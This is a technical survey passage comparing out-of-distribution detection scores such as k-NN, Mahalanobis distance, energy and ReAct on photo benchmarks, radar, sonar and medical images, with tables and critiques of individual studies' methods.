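*RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with 34 others on the three OpenOOD benchmarks that use a ResNet-18. The table shows AUROC averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. GEN is a score computed from the softmax probabilities of the most probable classes.

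| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 84.1 | 89.5 |
| ViM | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 87.7 |
| ReAct | 83.3 | 87.7 |
| GEN | 84.4 | 87.5 |
| Energy | 83.7 | 87.3 |
| MSP | 83.9 | 86.2 |
| ASH | 78.6 | 84.3 |
| RankOOD, with retraining | 85.4 | 89.7 |

Among the post-hoc scores shown, k-NN is best on far-OOD images and within 0.3 points of the best on near-OOD images. It looks like a strong default for a ResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way, though it does poorly on ImageNet-1K's near-OOD images.

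RankOOD retrains the network so that, for each predicted class, the logits of the other classes follow a fixed order. An image that breaks this order gets a higher OOD score. RankOOD's lead over k-NN on far-OOD images is negligible. The AUROCs of the older scores match OpenOOD's to the last digit, so Denipitiyage and colleagues appear to have copied them. If so, the older scores come from CIFAR networks trained for 100 passes through the data, while RankOOD's were trained for 500, and the longer training may account for part of its near-OOD gain.

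The FPR95 values in the same comparison also need caution, because Denipitiyage and colleagues define FPR95 the opposite way from Zhang and colleagues. If the older values are also copies, the columns mix two kinds of error. The values still show that scores with similar AUROCs can have very different FPR95s. On CIFAR-10's near-OOD images, the listed FPR95 is 48% for MSP and 61% for energy, although their AUROCs differ by only half a point.

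Retraining with LogitNorm, which keeps the logit vector at a fixed length during training, helped more clearly on CIFAR-10. In OpenOOD, it reached 92.3 on near-OOD images and 96.7 on far-OOD images, better than any of the post-hoc scores. On ImageNet-1K, it reached only 74.6 and 91.5, well below ASH on an ordinary network.

New post-hoc methods still commonly use the classifiers that OpenOOD supplies, as *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) does. Comparisons are then fair in the sense that every score gets the same features, but they also favor scores that happen to suit those networks, which is the problem Krumpl and colleagues identified.

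### Transformers and pretrained networks

Higher classification accuracy has not always improved OOD detection. Zhang and colleagues tested two transformers that classified about 81% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76% for the ResNet-50, and found no clear improvement in detection. ReAct and ASH, which led on the ResNet-50, did much worse on the transformers, while the relative Mahalanobis distance did better. ASH did worse because its pruning discards informative negative features. Krumpl and colleagues found the same pattern on four ViTs, where k-NN, relative Mahalanobis and Gram held up better than activation shaping.

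Other recent studies also favor feature-based scores on transformers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found that scores based on residuals or reconstruction error performed best on fine-tuned ViTs. Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ performed best on most of the ImageNet networks they tested. The plain Mahalanobis distance's last place on the OpenOOD ResNet-50 therefore does not rule out the whole family on other networks.

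Large-scale pretraining improves detection more generally. DINOv2 is an image encoder trained on a very large collection of unlabeled photographs. Zhang and colleagues compared DINOv2, using its publicly released linear classifier, with a ViT of similar size trained on ImageNet. The DINOv2 classifier detected both near-OOD and far-OOD images better with both MSP and the maximum logit.

Feature distances also work well on such encoders. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 92.2 for k-NN on DINOv2 features, with ImageNet-1K as the ID data. This can't be compared directly with k-NN's 90.2 on the ResNet-50 because the paper's OOD sets (iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures) differ from OpenOOD's.

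*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) computes a Mahalanobis distance without class labels. Averaged over nine image tasks, its AUROC was 97.5 with DINOv2 and 99.0 with the newer DINOv3, using encoders of the same size class. Both encoders scored at least 99.7 on seven of the tasks. On the other two, the score rose from 82.9 with DINOv2 to 99.0 with DINOv3 on one and fell from 95.2 to 92.3 on the other, so the newer encoder is not better for every kind of unfamiliar image.

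When an encoder is pretrained on a huge photo collection, that collection probably includes many of the objects in the OOD sets, even if the classifier on top of the encoder has no class for them. Krumpl and colleagues used only networks trained on ImageNet to avoid this overlap. The overlap may help users, since an encoder that already represents bottles well can more easily tell them from dogs. But it also makes high scores on everyday photographs weak evidence of performance on objects or sensors that the pretraining images did not cover.

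## How the scores rank on radar and sonar images

Radar and sonar images differ greatly from the everyday photographs used to build most encoders and benchmarks. Researchers have tested the scores on radar and sonar images in small, separate experiments, and no score performs best in all of them.

Besides having speckle and similar echoes from different vehicles, SAR images depend more strongly on the viewing angle than photographs do. For example, a vehicle casts a shorter shadow when the radar views it from a steeper angle (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*).

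### Five known vehicles and a shrinking training set

Lee and Kim made the most detailed comparison of feature-based scores on SAR images. They trained A-ConvNet, a small convolutional network designed for SAR, on images of five MSTAR vehicles and used images of the other five as OOD data. They repeated the experiment with fewer training images, down to 5% of the original number. The test set always had 1,825 images of known vehicles and 1,677 of unknown ones.

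Besides k-NN, Mahalanobis and ViM, they tested OpenMax and a correlation score. OpenMax models how far training images lie from their class average and uses this to move some softmax probability to an "unknown" class. The correlation score is one minus the average correlation between the new image's features and those of the training images. The table gives AUROC.

| Training images | k-NN | Mahalanobis | ViM | OpenMax | Correlation |
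|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,784 | 0.946 | 0.929 | 0.790 | 0.847 | 0.921 |
| 893 | 0.941 | 0.922 | 0.721 | 0.815 | 0.904 |
| 448 | 0.878 | 0.910 | 0.749 | 0.742 | 0.807 |
| 180 | 0.792 | 0.849 | 0.728 | 0.741 | 0.726 |
| 90 | 0.596 | 0.799 | 0.546 | 0.551 | 0.532 |

k-NN is slightly ahead with all the images, but Mahalanobis overtakes it between 893 and 448 images. From the largest to the smallest training set, k-NN loses 35 points of AUROC and Mahalanobis only 13. ViM is far behind both throughout, although it did well on several photo benchmarks. With 90 images, Mahalanobis is the only score clearly better than chance, and even its FPR95 is 62%.

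Lee and Kim report one result per setting, so the table doesn't show how much the scores would change with a new training run. The change can be large on radar images. When Rainey and colleagues trained the same network 50 times from different random starting weights, its average accuracy per class on MSTAR images ranged from 70% to 87%. A gap of one or two points between k-NN and Mahalanobis could easily reverse in another run, though the 20-point gap at 90 images is less likely to.

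Lee and Kim used Euclidean distance for k-NN, but they don't state k or whether they scaled the features to unit length, and both choices affect the results. In the smallest training set, one vehicle has only 12 images and the largest class has 35. If k stayed the same in every run and exceeded 12, some of k-NN's sharp drop in performance would come from a badly chosen k rather than from the lack of images.

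The test set may also contain training images. It has 3,502 images, 299 more than the standard split, and the extra images all seem to be of one vehicle, the 2S1 self-propelled gun. The training set has exactly 299 images of the 2S1. If those images are in both sets, the task was easier with the full training set than with the reduced ones. But the effect on AUROC would be small. Even if k-NN ranked these images perfectly, its AUROC on the rest would still be 0.935.

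The calculation of AUROC is also unclear. Lee and Kim describe a procedure for methods that produce a separate score for each class. It estimates, for each class i, the share Fᵢ of training scores below the new image's score, and combines the classes as

P = exp(−β · Σᵢ (1 − Fᵢ))

with β = 120. (The printed formula has the opposite sign in the exponent, which would give values above 1.) Lee and Kim warn that AUROC may depend heavily on β, but β multiplies the whole sum, so apart from rounding it can't change the order of the images.

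The figures for the plain scores, including the Mahalanobis distance, most likely come from the raw distances, which is the usual method, and not from this procedure. With 90 training images, almost every test image, known or unknown, had a larger Mahalanobis distance than all the training images. The procedure would then give nearly all test images P = 1, unless the estimate of Fᵢ was heavily smoothed, and AUROC would be about 0.50 instead of the reported 0.80.

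### Changing which vehicles are unknown

The choice of unknown vehicles matters more than the choice of score. Lee and Kim kept 25% of the training images and tried five ways of dividing the ten vehicles into known and unknown. The last column shows their own method, which applies the Mahalanobis distance to residuals.

| Known vehicles | k-NN | Mahalanobis | ViM | Mahalanobis on residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
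| 2S1, BMP2, BRDM2, BTR60, BTR70 | 0.878 | 0.910 | 0.749 | 0.869 |
| D7, T62, T72, ZIL131, ZSU23 | 0.631 | 0.449 | 0.506 | 0.631 |
| 2S1, BRDM2, BTR60, T62, T72 | 0.840 | 0.716 | 0.716 | 0.811 |
| all except 2S1, BMP2, BTR70 | 0.911 | 0.463 | 0.591 | 0.871 |
| 2S1, BMP2, BRDM2 | 0.937 | 0.918 | 0.857 | 0.944 |

Mahalanobis ranges from 0.449, which is below chance, to 0.918, and averages 0.69. k-NN ranges from 0.631 to 0.937, averages 0.84, and beats Mahalanobis in four of the five splits.

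This weakens the first experiment's evidence for preferring Mahalanobis on small training sets. The training sets here have 325 to 607 images, about the size at which Mahalanobis had already overtaken k-NN in that experiment. But Lee and Kim shrank the training set only for the split in the top row, the only split where Mahalanobis wins. Mahalanobis may well hold up better with 90 images, but these results don't justify choosing it over k-NN for a few hundred.

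In the fourth split, the features clearly contain the information that Mahalanobis misses, since k-NN reaches 0.911 and the residual method 0.871. The residual method first shifts and rescales every feature vector so that its entries have mean 0 and variance 1. It then subtracts training vectors from the new image's vector, one class at a time, and scores the differences instead of the vector itself. If two such vectors have correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is

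2(1 − ρ)

which is 0.2 for ρ = 0.9 and 2 for ρ = 0. An image of a known vehicle should therefore give small differences for one class, and an unknown vehicle should give large ones for all of them. Lee and Kim also expect the subtraction to cancel background clutter that both images share.

The residuals improve Mahalanobis in four of the five splits but don't fix its weakness with small training sets. In the first experiment, they raised AUROC from 0.929 to 0.970 with all the images but lowered it from 0.799 to 0.702 with only 90. Their average over the five splits, 0.83, is no better than plain k-NN's.

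### A high AUROC with an unusable threshold

Lee and Kim also tested the scores with fixed thresholds. For each known vehicle, they set the threshold at the highest score among its training images. They flagged a test image if its score exceeded the threshold for every vehicle. The table covers the first experiment.

| Training images | Mahalanobis, known accepted | Mahalanobis, unknown caught | k-NN, known accepted | k-NN, unknown caught |
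|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,784 | 98.7% | 8.7% | 69.1% | 95.8% |
| 893 | 98.4% | 25.6% | 56.2% | 97.9% |
| 448 | 85.3% | 79.6% | 63.2% | 90.0% |
| 180 | 1.9% | 100% | 70.9% | 72.3% |
| 90 | 0.7% | 100% | 99.1% | 2.4% |

With all the training images, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.929 but detected only 8.65% of the unknown vehicles, about 145 of 1,677 images. With 180 or 90 training images, it detected every unknown vehicle but also rejected at least 98% of the known ones. AUROC fell by only 13 points, although the same rule went from accepting almost every image to rejecting almost every image. k-NN rejected fewer images as the training set shrank, and ended up accepting nearly all of them.

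At 180 images, Mahalanobis has the higher AUROC, but k-NN gives the right decision on 72% of the test images and Mahalanobis on only 49%. An operator who chose between them by AUROC would get the worse detector. This happens because the threshold depends on the most extreme training image of each class and on images already used to fit the distance.

### Energy and ReAct on radar data

Lee and Kim list energy, maximum logit and ReAct among the available methods but do not test them. The closest comparison that includes all three uses a different kind of radar, a small indoor sensor that measures the distance and movement of objects in front of it. *FOOD* (Kahya, Sivrikaya and colleagues, 2024) used this sensor to recognize the faces of three people from 25 centimeters away, with 13 other people as OOD data. *FARE* (Kahya, Sivrikaya and colleagues, 2025) extended this to five known and 11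 unknown people.

In both cases, they trained a ResNet-34 that recognized about 99% of the known faces correctly, then applied all the standard scores to it. Their own methods instead train autoencoders to compress and reconstruct the internal features of a separate network, and use the reconstruction error as the OOD score. The table gives AUROC averaged over the known people. GradNorm scores inputs by the size of the network's gradients.

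| Score | Three known faces | Five known faces |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Energy | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Maximum logit | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| ReAct | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mahalanobis | n/a | 0.53 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| GradNorm | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Autoencoders | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Energy, maximum logit, ReAct and Mahalanobis all perform close to chance or below it. ReAct is worse than plain energy in both experiments, and MSP drops from the best of the four logit-based scores to the worst. A classifier that correctly identifies 99% of known faces can therefore be almost useless for detecting unknown faces with these scores.

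The table is poor evidence for ranking the scores, however. GradNorm's AUROC of 0.06 means that it separates known from unknown faces well, but in the wrong direction. Reversing its sign would give 0.94, nearly as good as the autoencoders. Either the meaning of the gradients changed between two similar experiments, or the sign was wrong in one of them.

Energy and maximum logit also differ more than they should. For one of the five people, maximum logit has an AUROC of 0.57 and energy has an AUROC of 0.29. With only five classes, such a gap is possible if the network's logits are all close together, but an error in one of the scores is at least as likely.

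These data sets also have many images despite having few classes. The five-face network had 53,536 training frames, and the three-face network had 171,118. The frames come from two-minute recordings, and in the three-face experiment the sensor took one every 50 milliseconds, so neighboring frames are nearly the same. The results show what can happen with very few classes, but not what happens with a small training set.

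The autoencoders' lead is so large that it is probably real, but its cause is uncertain because they use a different network from the other scores. They also use earlier layers. In the five-face experiment, autoencoders on the first layer alone had an AUROC of 0.90, and adding the later layers raised it to 0.97. Much of the difference between known and unknown faces is therefore already present in the first layer, before the features that most post-hoc scores use.

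The earlier paper *Reconstruction-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Short-Range FMCW Radar* (Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach, 2023) used a walking person as the only known class and moving objects, such as fans and robot vacuum cleaners, as OOD data. The tests took place in four rooms that the training data did not include. The paper's autoencoder reached an AUROC of 0.907, and the lowest AUROC among all the detectors was 0.08.

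The paper also compares MSP and energy, but neither makes much sense for a network with only one class. Softmax over one class always gives a probability of 1, so MSP is the same for every image. Energy is the negative of the single logit, and the cross-entropy loss is zero whatever that logit's value, so the loss doesn't train it. The paper doesn't explain how its one-class networks avoided these problems. Detection with a single known class needs a feature-based score or a separate model.

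ReAct with energy has had more success on SAR images of the sea, in a competition entry by Xu, Han and colleagues (2024), *Technical report on target classification in SAR track*. The task was to learn to recognize seven phenomena, such as eddies, rainfall and internal waves, from 1,500 training images, and to detect images that belonged to none of these classes. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a large Swin transformer pre-trained on photographs, clipped its features at the 90th percentile, and set the energy threshold to accept 99% of the training images.

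Adding this step raised accuracy on the 1,000 test images from 97.3% to 98.7%. But the network without it could not reject images, so any reasonable detector might have produced a similar gain. In a separate test, accuracy was 99.0% without ReAct and 99.2% with it. Xu and colleagues give no AUROC and tried no other OOD score, so their entry shows that ReAct can be used on SAR images with a few hundred examples per class, but not that it is a good choice. On ImageNet, a smaller Swin transformer of the same type did much better with Mahalanobis than with energy.

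### Which scores have met on equal terms

A fair comparison applies the scores to the same network and the same images. The radar experiments fall into two groups that hardly overlap.

| Data | Compared on one network | Not included |
|---|---|---|
| MSTAR vehicles (Lee and Kim) | k-NN, Mahalanobis, ViM, OpenMax | energy, maximum logit, ReAct |
| Three faces (Kahya and colleagues) | MSP, energy, maximum logit, ReAct | Mahalanobis, k-NN, ViM |
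| Five faces (Kahya and colleagues) | MSP, energy, maximum logit, ReAct, Mahalanobis | k-NN, ViM |

Only Mahalanobis appears in both groups. None of the experiments tests energy and k-NN on the same radar classifier, so they don't show which is better for SAR vehicles. The two can't be compared indirectly through their results against Mahalanobis, because its AUROC on MSTAR alone varies by 47 points with the choice of vehicles. There appears to be no comparison of this kind for infrared images.

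### Unfamiliar images that the classifier still recognizes

Rainey and colleagues tested only k-NN, so their work doesn't rank the scores, but it helps interpret a flag on radar images. They trained ten-class networks on 806 simulated SAR images from SAMPLE, which pairs simulated images with real MSTAR images of the same vehicles. Adding heavy random noise to the training images made the networks much better at recognizing the real ones. They set the k-NN threshold to flag about 1% of the noisy simulated images.

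The table gives the range over four of the trained networks, with k = 1.

| Test images | Flagged as OOD | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| simulated, with the same noise | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| real, similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| real, 30° above the horizontal | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| photographs of small objects | 100% | n/a |
| random noise | 100% | n/a |

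The k-NN detector flagged most of the clean simulated images, yet the networks classified them about as well as the noisy ones. One network's accuracy was 98.2% on the flagged images and 98.9% on the rest. The detector picked up a difference from the training data that had little effect on classification.

Rainey and colleagues conclude that OOD detection can't replace a measure of classification performance. This is right for whole data sets, but flags still gave some information about individual real images. At similar angles, all four networks were between 10 and 24 percentage points less accurate on flagged images than on accepted ones. Only 114 images are at 30°, and no network accepted more than 21 of them, which is too few to tell whether the same holds there.

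Feature distances did well in the last two rows. k-NN rejected every photograph and every noise image, whereas the version of MSP that Inkawhich tested usually gave digits and noise higher confidence than real vehicles. This isn't a direct comparison, because the networks and training data differ. But a detector for a radar system should at least reject inputs that aren't radar images, and k-NN did so without any examples of them.

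### Sonar and the null space

Sonar raises similar difficulties. Aubard, Madureira and colleagues (2024), in *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics*, list speckle, echoes from the surface and seabed, interference from other sonars and differences between sonar brands, any of which can change how the same object looks in an image. They also decline to rank sonar classifiers by published results because researchers used different equipment and mostly private data, which makes it hard to rank OOD scores too.

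The clearest sonar result concerns null-space analysis, which Aubard and colleagues report as doing better than ReAct. It uses the directions in feature space that don't affect the outputs. They make up the null space of the layer's weight matrix W, the set of vectors v for which

Wv = 0

*Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) uses them to detect outliers in the same network that classifies the inputs.

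In a layer with three inputs and two outputs, whose weights are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the feature vectors (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 12) both produce the outputs 3 and 4, so MSP and energy can't tell them apart. The null space is the third axis, which has no effect on the outputs. It accounts for 0 of the first vector's length of 5 and 12 of the second's length of 13, or 0% and 92%. Null-space analysis treats a larger share as evidence that an input is unfamiliar. ViM's residual is similar, but it measures the part of the vector outside the directions in which the training features vary most.

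Cook, Khoury and colleagues (2023) applied null-space analysis to sonar in *Null Space Analysis for Detecting Unknown Objects During Automatic Target Recognition Tasks*. In automatic target recognition, a detector picks out points of interest, and a classifier then decides whether each is a target or a known type of false alarm. Null-space analysis is meant to catch the points that are neither, so that a person can review them. Cook and colleagues found that it outperformed similar methods.

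The result makes it plausible that sonar classifiers discard information that would reveal unfamiliar objects, which is an argument for trying feature-based scores on them. It doesn't show that a post-hoc null-space score would beat ReAct, because the method also adjusts the null space so that familiar data have as small a component in it as possible. *Competency Awareness Using Null Space Projections* (Cook, 2025) describes controlling the lengths of these projections throughout the network. ReAct is applied to a network that hasn't been prepared for it in this way.

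### Training with other radar images

The main alternative to post-hoc scores in SAR is outlier exposure, which adds auxiliary images to the training. Inkawhich used about 100,000 unlabeled radar images, 90% of them showing ships, first to train an encoder and then as the auxiliary set. The classifier on top of the encoder minimizes

L(vehicle images, correct labels) + 0.5 · L(auxiliary images, equal probabilities)

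where L is the cross-entropy loss.

The OOD score was MSP with the logits divided by 100 before the softmax. At such a high temperature, the score ranks images almost entirely by how far the largest logit exceeds the average logit, so it is closer to the maximum logit than to ordinary MSP. Each test used seven randomly chosen MSTAR vehicles as known classes and the other three as unknowns. Inkawhich averaged the results over 250 runs, so they depend much less on the choice of vehicles than results from a single split would. The table gives AUROC.

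| Images per vehicle | Held-out vehicles, ordinary | Held-out vehicles, with exposure | Simulated vehicles on grass, ordinary | Simulated vehicles on grass, with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.87 |

Outlier exposure greatly improves detection of the simulated vehicles but adds only 2 to 6 points for held-out MSTAR vehicles. Increasing the training images from 10 to 25 per vehicle helps more with the MSTAR vehicles, adding 12 points without any exposure. The network seems to learn from the ship images what lies far from the known vehicles, but not the boundaries between vehicle types. Exposure lowers accuracy slightly, from 90.6% to 89.3% with ten known vehicles and 25 images of each.

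*Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments* (Inkawhich, Davis et al., 2021) presents a stronger version of outlier exposure. It alters the auxiliary images adversarially before training the network to be uncertain about them, so the network can't rely on easy differences between the auxiliary and training images. On SAMPLE, this nearly doubled detection performance over the baseline in key settings. It worked particularly well when all the training images were simulated, which matters for vehicles that have no real radar images. But outlier exposure isn't a safe default for every radar task, because in the face experiments it beat MSP by 30 points with five known people and was slightly worse with three.

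Exposure also makes it harder to accept known vehicles under new conditions. After training at a depression angle of 17°, Inkawhich's network gave known vehicles seen at 30° about the same low confidence as unknown vehicles seen at a familiar angle. No threshold could therefore reject most of the unknown vehicles without also rejecting most of the known ones at 30°. The rejected answers would often have been right, unlike in Shaya's tests with larger changes of angle, since a four-vehicle classifier trained with 25 images of each vehicle was still 81% accurate at 30°.

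## How the scores rank on medical and biological images

None of the radar experiments ran energy and k-NN on the same classifier, but medical imaging studies have. Medical images present some of the same difficulties as radar. They come from specialized sensors, the classifiers often have only a few classes, and training data are limited, partly for privacy reasons. The broadest study, *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), compares 24 post-hoc methods on three classification tasks and 14 data sets.

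### Three medical tasks

The microscopy classifier sorts small crops of stained tissue into dividing cells, cells that only look like they are dividing, and everything else. The surgery classifier identifies the instrument in a video frame of a gallbladder operation, with an extra class for frames that show no instrument. The third classifier separates magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) brain scans of healthy people from those of people with Alzheimer's disease.

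| | Microscopy | Surgery | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Labeled images, all splits | 2,328 | 4,660 | 1,232 |
| Covariate shift | two other scanners | medium and heavy smoke | another scanner, another type of MRI |
| Near-OOD | other tumor types | other instruments and operations | strokes, brain tumors, CT scans |
| Far-OOD | cervical and breast cells with other stains | bowel polyps, eye surgery | heart, abdomen |

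The smallest classes, a surgical probe with 125 frames and Alzheimer's with 288 scans, are about as small as an MSTAR class. All three networks were pretrained on everyday photographs or videos. They were only moderately accurate, with F1 scores (which balance missed and wrong labels) between 0.74 and 0.82.

Gutbrod and colleagues treat covariate shift differently from Zhang and colleagues. In Gutbrod's tests, a good score flags images from an unfamiliar scanner, because a hospital may want a warning about them.

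### The medical order and the ImageNet order

The table gives AUROC on near-OOD images. The last column comes from the same code, applied to an ImageNet-1K classifier.

| Score | Microscopy | Surgery | Brain MRI | Medical average | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| ViM | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| ViM's residual alone | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
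| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| k-NN | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| SCALE | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| ReAct | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| ASH | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| MSP | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Energy | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.76 |

The five scores with the highest medical averages rank lowest on ImageNet-1K. The order of the other six changes less, and the activation-shaping methods still beat MSP and energy.

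The first row can't be compared fairly with the others because it shows Lee and colleagues' full method, which uses OOD examples to set its layer weights. ViM has the best average among the scores that use only the last layer.

Other scores had an advantage too, because Gutbrod and colleagues tuned the adjustable ones on near-OOD validation images. Tuning gave k = 5 for microscopy and MRI, compared with 200 for ImageNet-1K. For SCALE and ASH, the selected percentile was the lowest or highest available in every medical task, so a wider search might have improved their results. The study used only one trained network per task, so the results have no error bars for variation between training runs.

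Relative Mahalanobis distance does worse than plain Mahalanobis distance on all three medical tasks, although it is 22 points better on ImageNet-1K. Much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar medical images probably lies in the directions that the background distance cancels, as it did for the house-number images.

On far-OOD images, feature-based scores do well in microscopy and MRI but not in surgery.

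| Score | Microscopy | Surgery | Brain MRI | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 0.85 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.91 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| k-NN | 0.90 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| SCALE | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| ReAct | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| ASH | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Energy | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Every microscopy FPR95 value is a multiple of 1/251, and the test set has 251 ID crops, so FPR95 must be the share of ID images falsely flagged as OOD. The paper describes the other definition, the share of OOD images mistaken for ID. When the threshold is set to catch 95% of the near-OOD microscopy images, the last-layer Mahalanobis distance also flags 84% of the ID crops on average.

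### Why surgery produces values below chance

On frames of robotic surgery, the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.41 for k-NN and 0.14 for energy. The classifier often labels the robotic tools as graspers. Its average probability for that label is 94% on these frames, compared with 79% when it predicts a grasper on ID frames. Gutbrod and colleagues found that the features of the robotic tools cluster near those of graspers. The Mahalanobis distance can still separate the two groups if they differ in directions where the training features hardly vary, because it magnifies differences in those directions, unlike k-NN.

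Energy has an AUROC of 0.27 on the bowel images, and the network is more confident that they contain no instrument than it is on ID frames. However, only ten of the 1,000 images contain an instrument, so this prediction is usually correct. A radar classifier with a class for empty ground could behave the same way on any picture without a vehicle.

The smoke results are probably an artifact of how the videos were split. On medium smoke, energy and k-NN both have an AUROC of 0.24. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that the smoke is often faint and away from the instrument, but this should bring AUROC close to 0.5, not far below it. Four of the five operations that supply the smoky test frames also supplied training frames, while all the clear test frames come from an operation that was not in the training data. The smoky frames may therefore score as more in-distribution because the training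 data included most of the same patients. The same could happen with MSTAR if only one of the two test groups contained near-duplicates of training images.

### A new scanner or a new kind of object

Most of the near-OOD sets differ from the training images in both content and equipment, but a few partly separate the two. In microscopy, two sets differ only in the scanner, and two others show new tumor types with the same scanner, hospital and staining. In surgery, one set shows new instruments in the same type of operation, although the videos come from another collection.

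| Score | Microscopy, new scanner | Microscopy, new tumor type | Surgery, new instruments | MRI, new scanner | MRI, strokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| ViM | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| k-NN | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| MSP | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
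| Energy | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| ReAct | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

When only the tumor type changes, the last-layer scores are nearly tied. With 251 ID crops, each AUROC has a sampling error of about 2 points, and probably more because the crops come from only five slides. The multi-layer distance is still ahead, but its AUROC is only 0.73, compared with about 0.99 or higher on the five tumor sets where the equipment or staining also changed. Much of its advantage therefore comes from recognizing the equipment. This is probably because early layers respond to simple properties such as edges and colors, as Gutbrod and colleagues explain.

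A dividing cell in a new type of tumor is still a dividing cell, so the classifier's three labels still apply and the tumor type isn't clearly a new class. New surgical instruments are a better example of a new class, and on those the last-layer Mahalanobis distance does slightly worse than energy.

Feature-based scores look much better on the MRI scans, but k-NN separates a new scanner from the familiar ones about as well as it separates strokes from healthy or Alzheimer's brains. The stroke scans come from a different collection, so k-NN may be detecting the scanner instead of the stroke. None of the sets contains strokes scanned on the familiar scanners, which would be needed to tell the two apart.

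### The best layer depends on the anomaly

In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) examined the choice of layer. They trained networks on chest X-rays and computed a Mahalanobis distance after every operation, including each convolution, normalization and ReLU.

The first tests used images that the network had not seen, with artificial marks added. Gray squares were easiest to detect in the earlier layers, while white rings were easiest at a different depth. The layer weights that worked best for one mark worsened detection of the other. The distance was usually more useful just after a ReLU than just before it, and it was poor at the last hidden layer, where most studies measure it.

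They then tested two real changes. In the first, the network learned to detect fluid around the lungs from scans of patients without medical devices, and the OOD images showed pacemakers. In the second, it learned from men's scans, and the OOD images were women's. The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-18.

| Score | Pacemakers | Women's scans |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 0.57 | 0.56 |
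| Mahalanobis, sum of all layers | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| The same, without the last hidden layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Mahalanobis, best single position | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Best of four groups of layers | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The best position was the 51st operation for pacemakers and the 44th for women's scans. Finding the best position requires OOD images, so the result in that row is an upper limit rather than what a user could expect.

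Their remedy, multi-branch Mahalanobis, uses four detectors instead of one:

1. Divide the network into four branches at the points where it reduces the image's resolution.
2. At each layer ℓ, compute the distance d_ℓ(x), subtract its mean m_ℓ over the training images, and divide by its standard deviation s_ℓ.
3. Add the results within each branch b:

   D_b(x) = Σ (d_ℓ(x) − m_ℓ) / s_ℓ

4. Flag the image if any of the four sums exceeds its own threshold.

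Without the scaling, a layer with large distances could dominate the sum. The last row of the table uses only the distances after ReLUs. Pacemakers were easiest to detect in the fourth branch and women's scans in the third.

Setting the four thresholds is difficult. Anthony and Kamnitsas searched for the values that worked best on both kinds of OOD image. With these values, balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of ID and OOD images classified correctly) was 71%, compared with 68% for a single weighted sum of layers. They present this as what is theoretically attainable, since the search used the OOD images. Without such images, the simplest change is to leave the last hidden layer out of an equally weighted sum. This helped less on VGG16, an older convolutional network, raising AUROC by 1 to 4 points.

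### Plankton and insects

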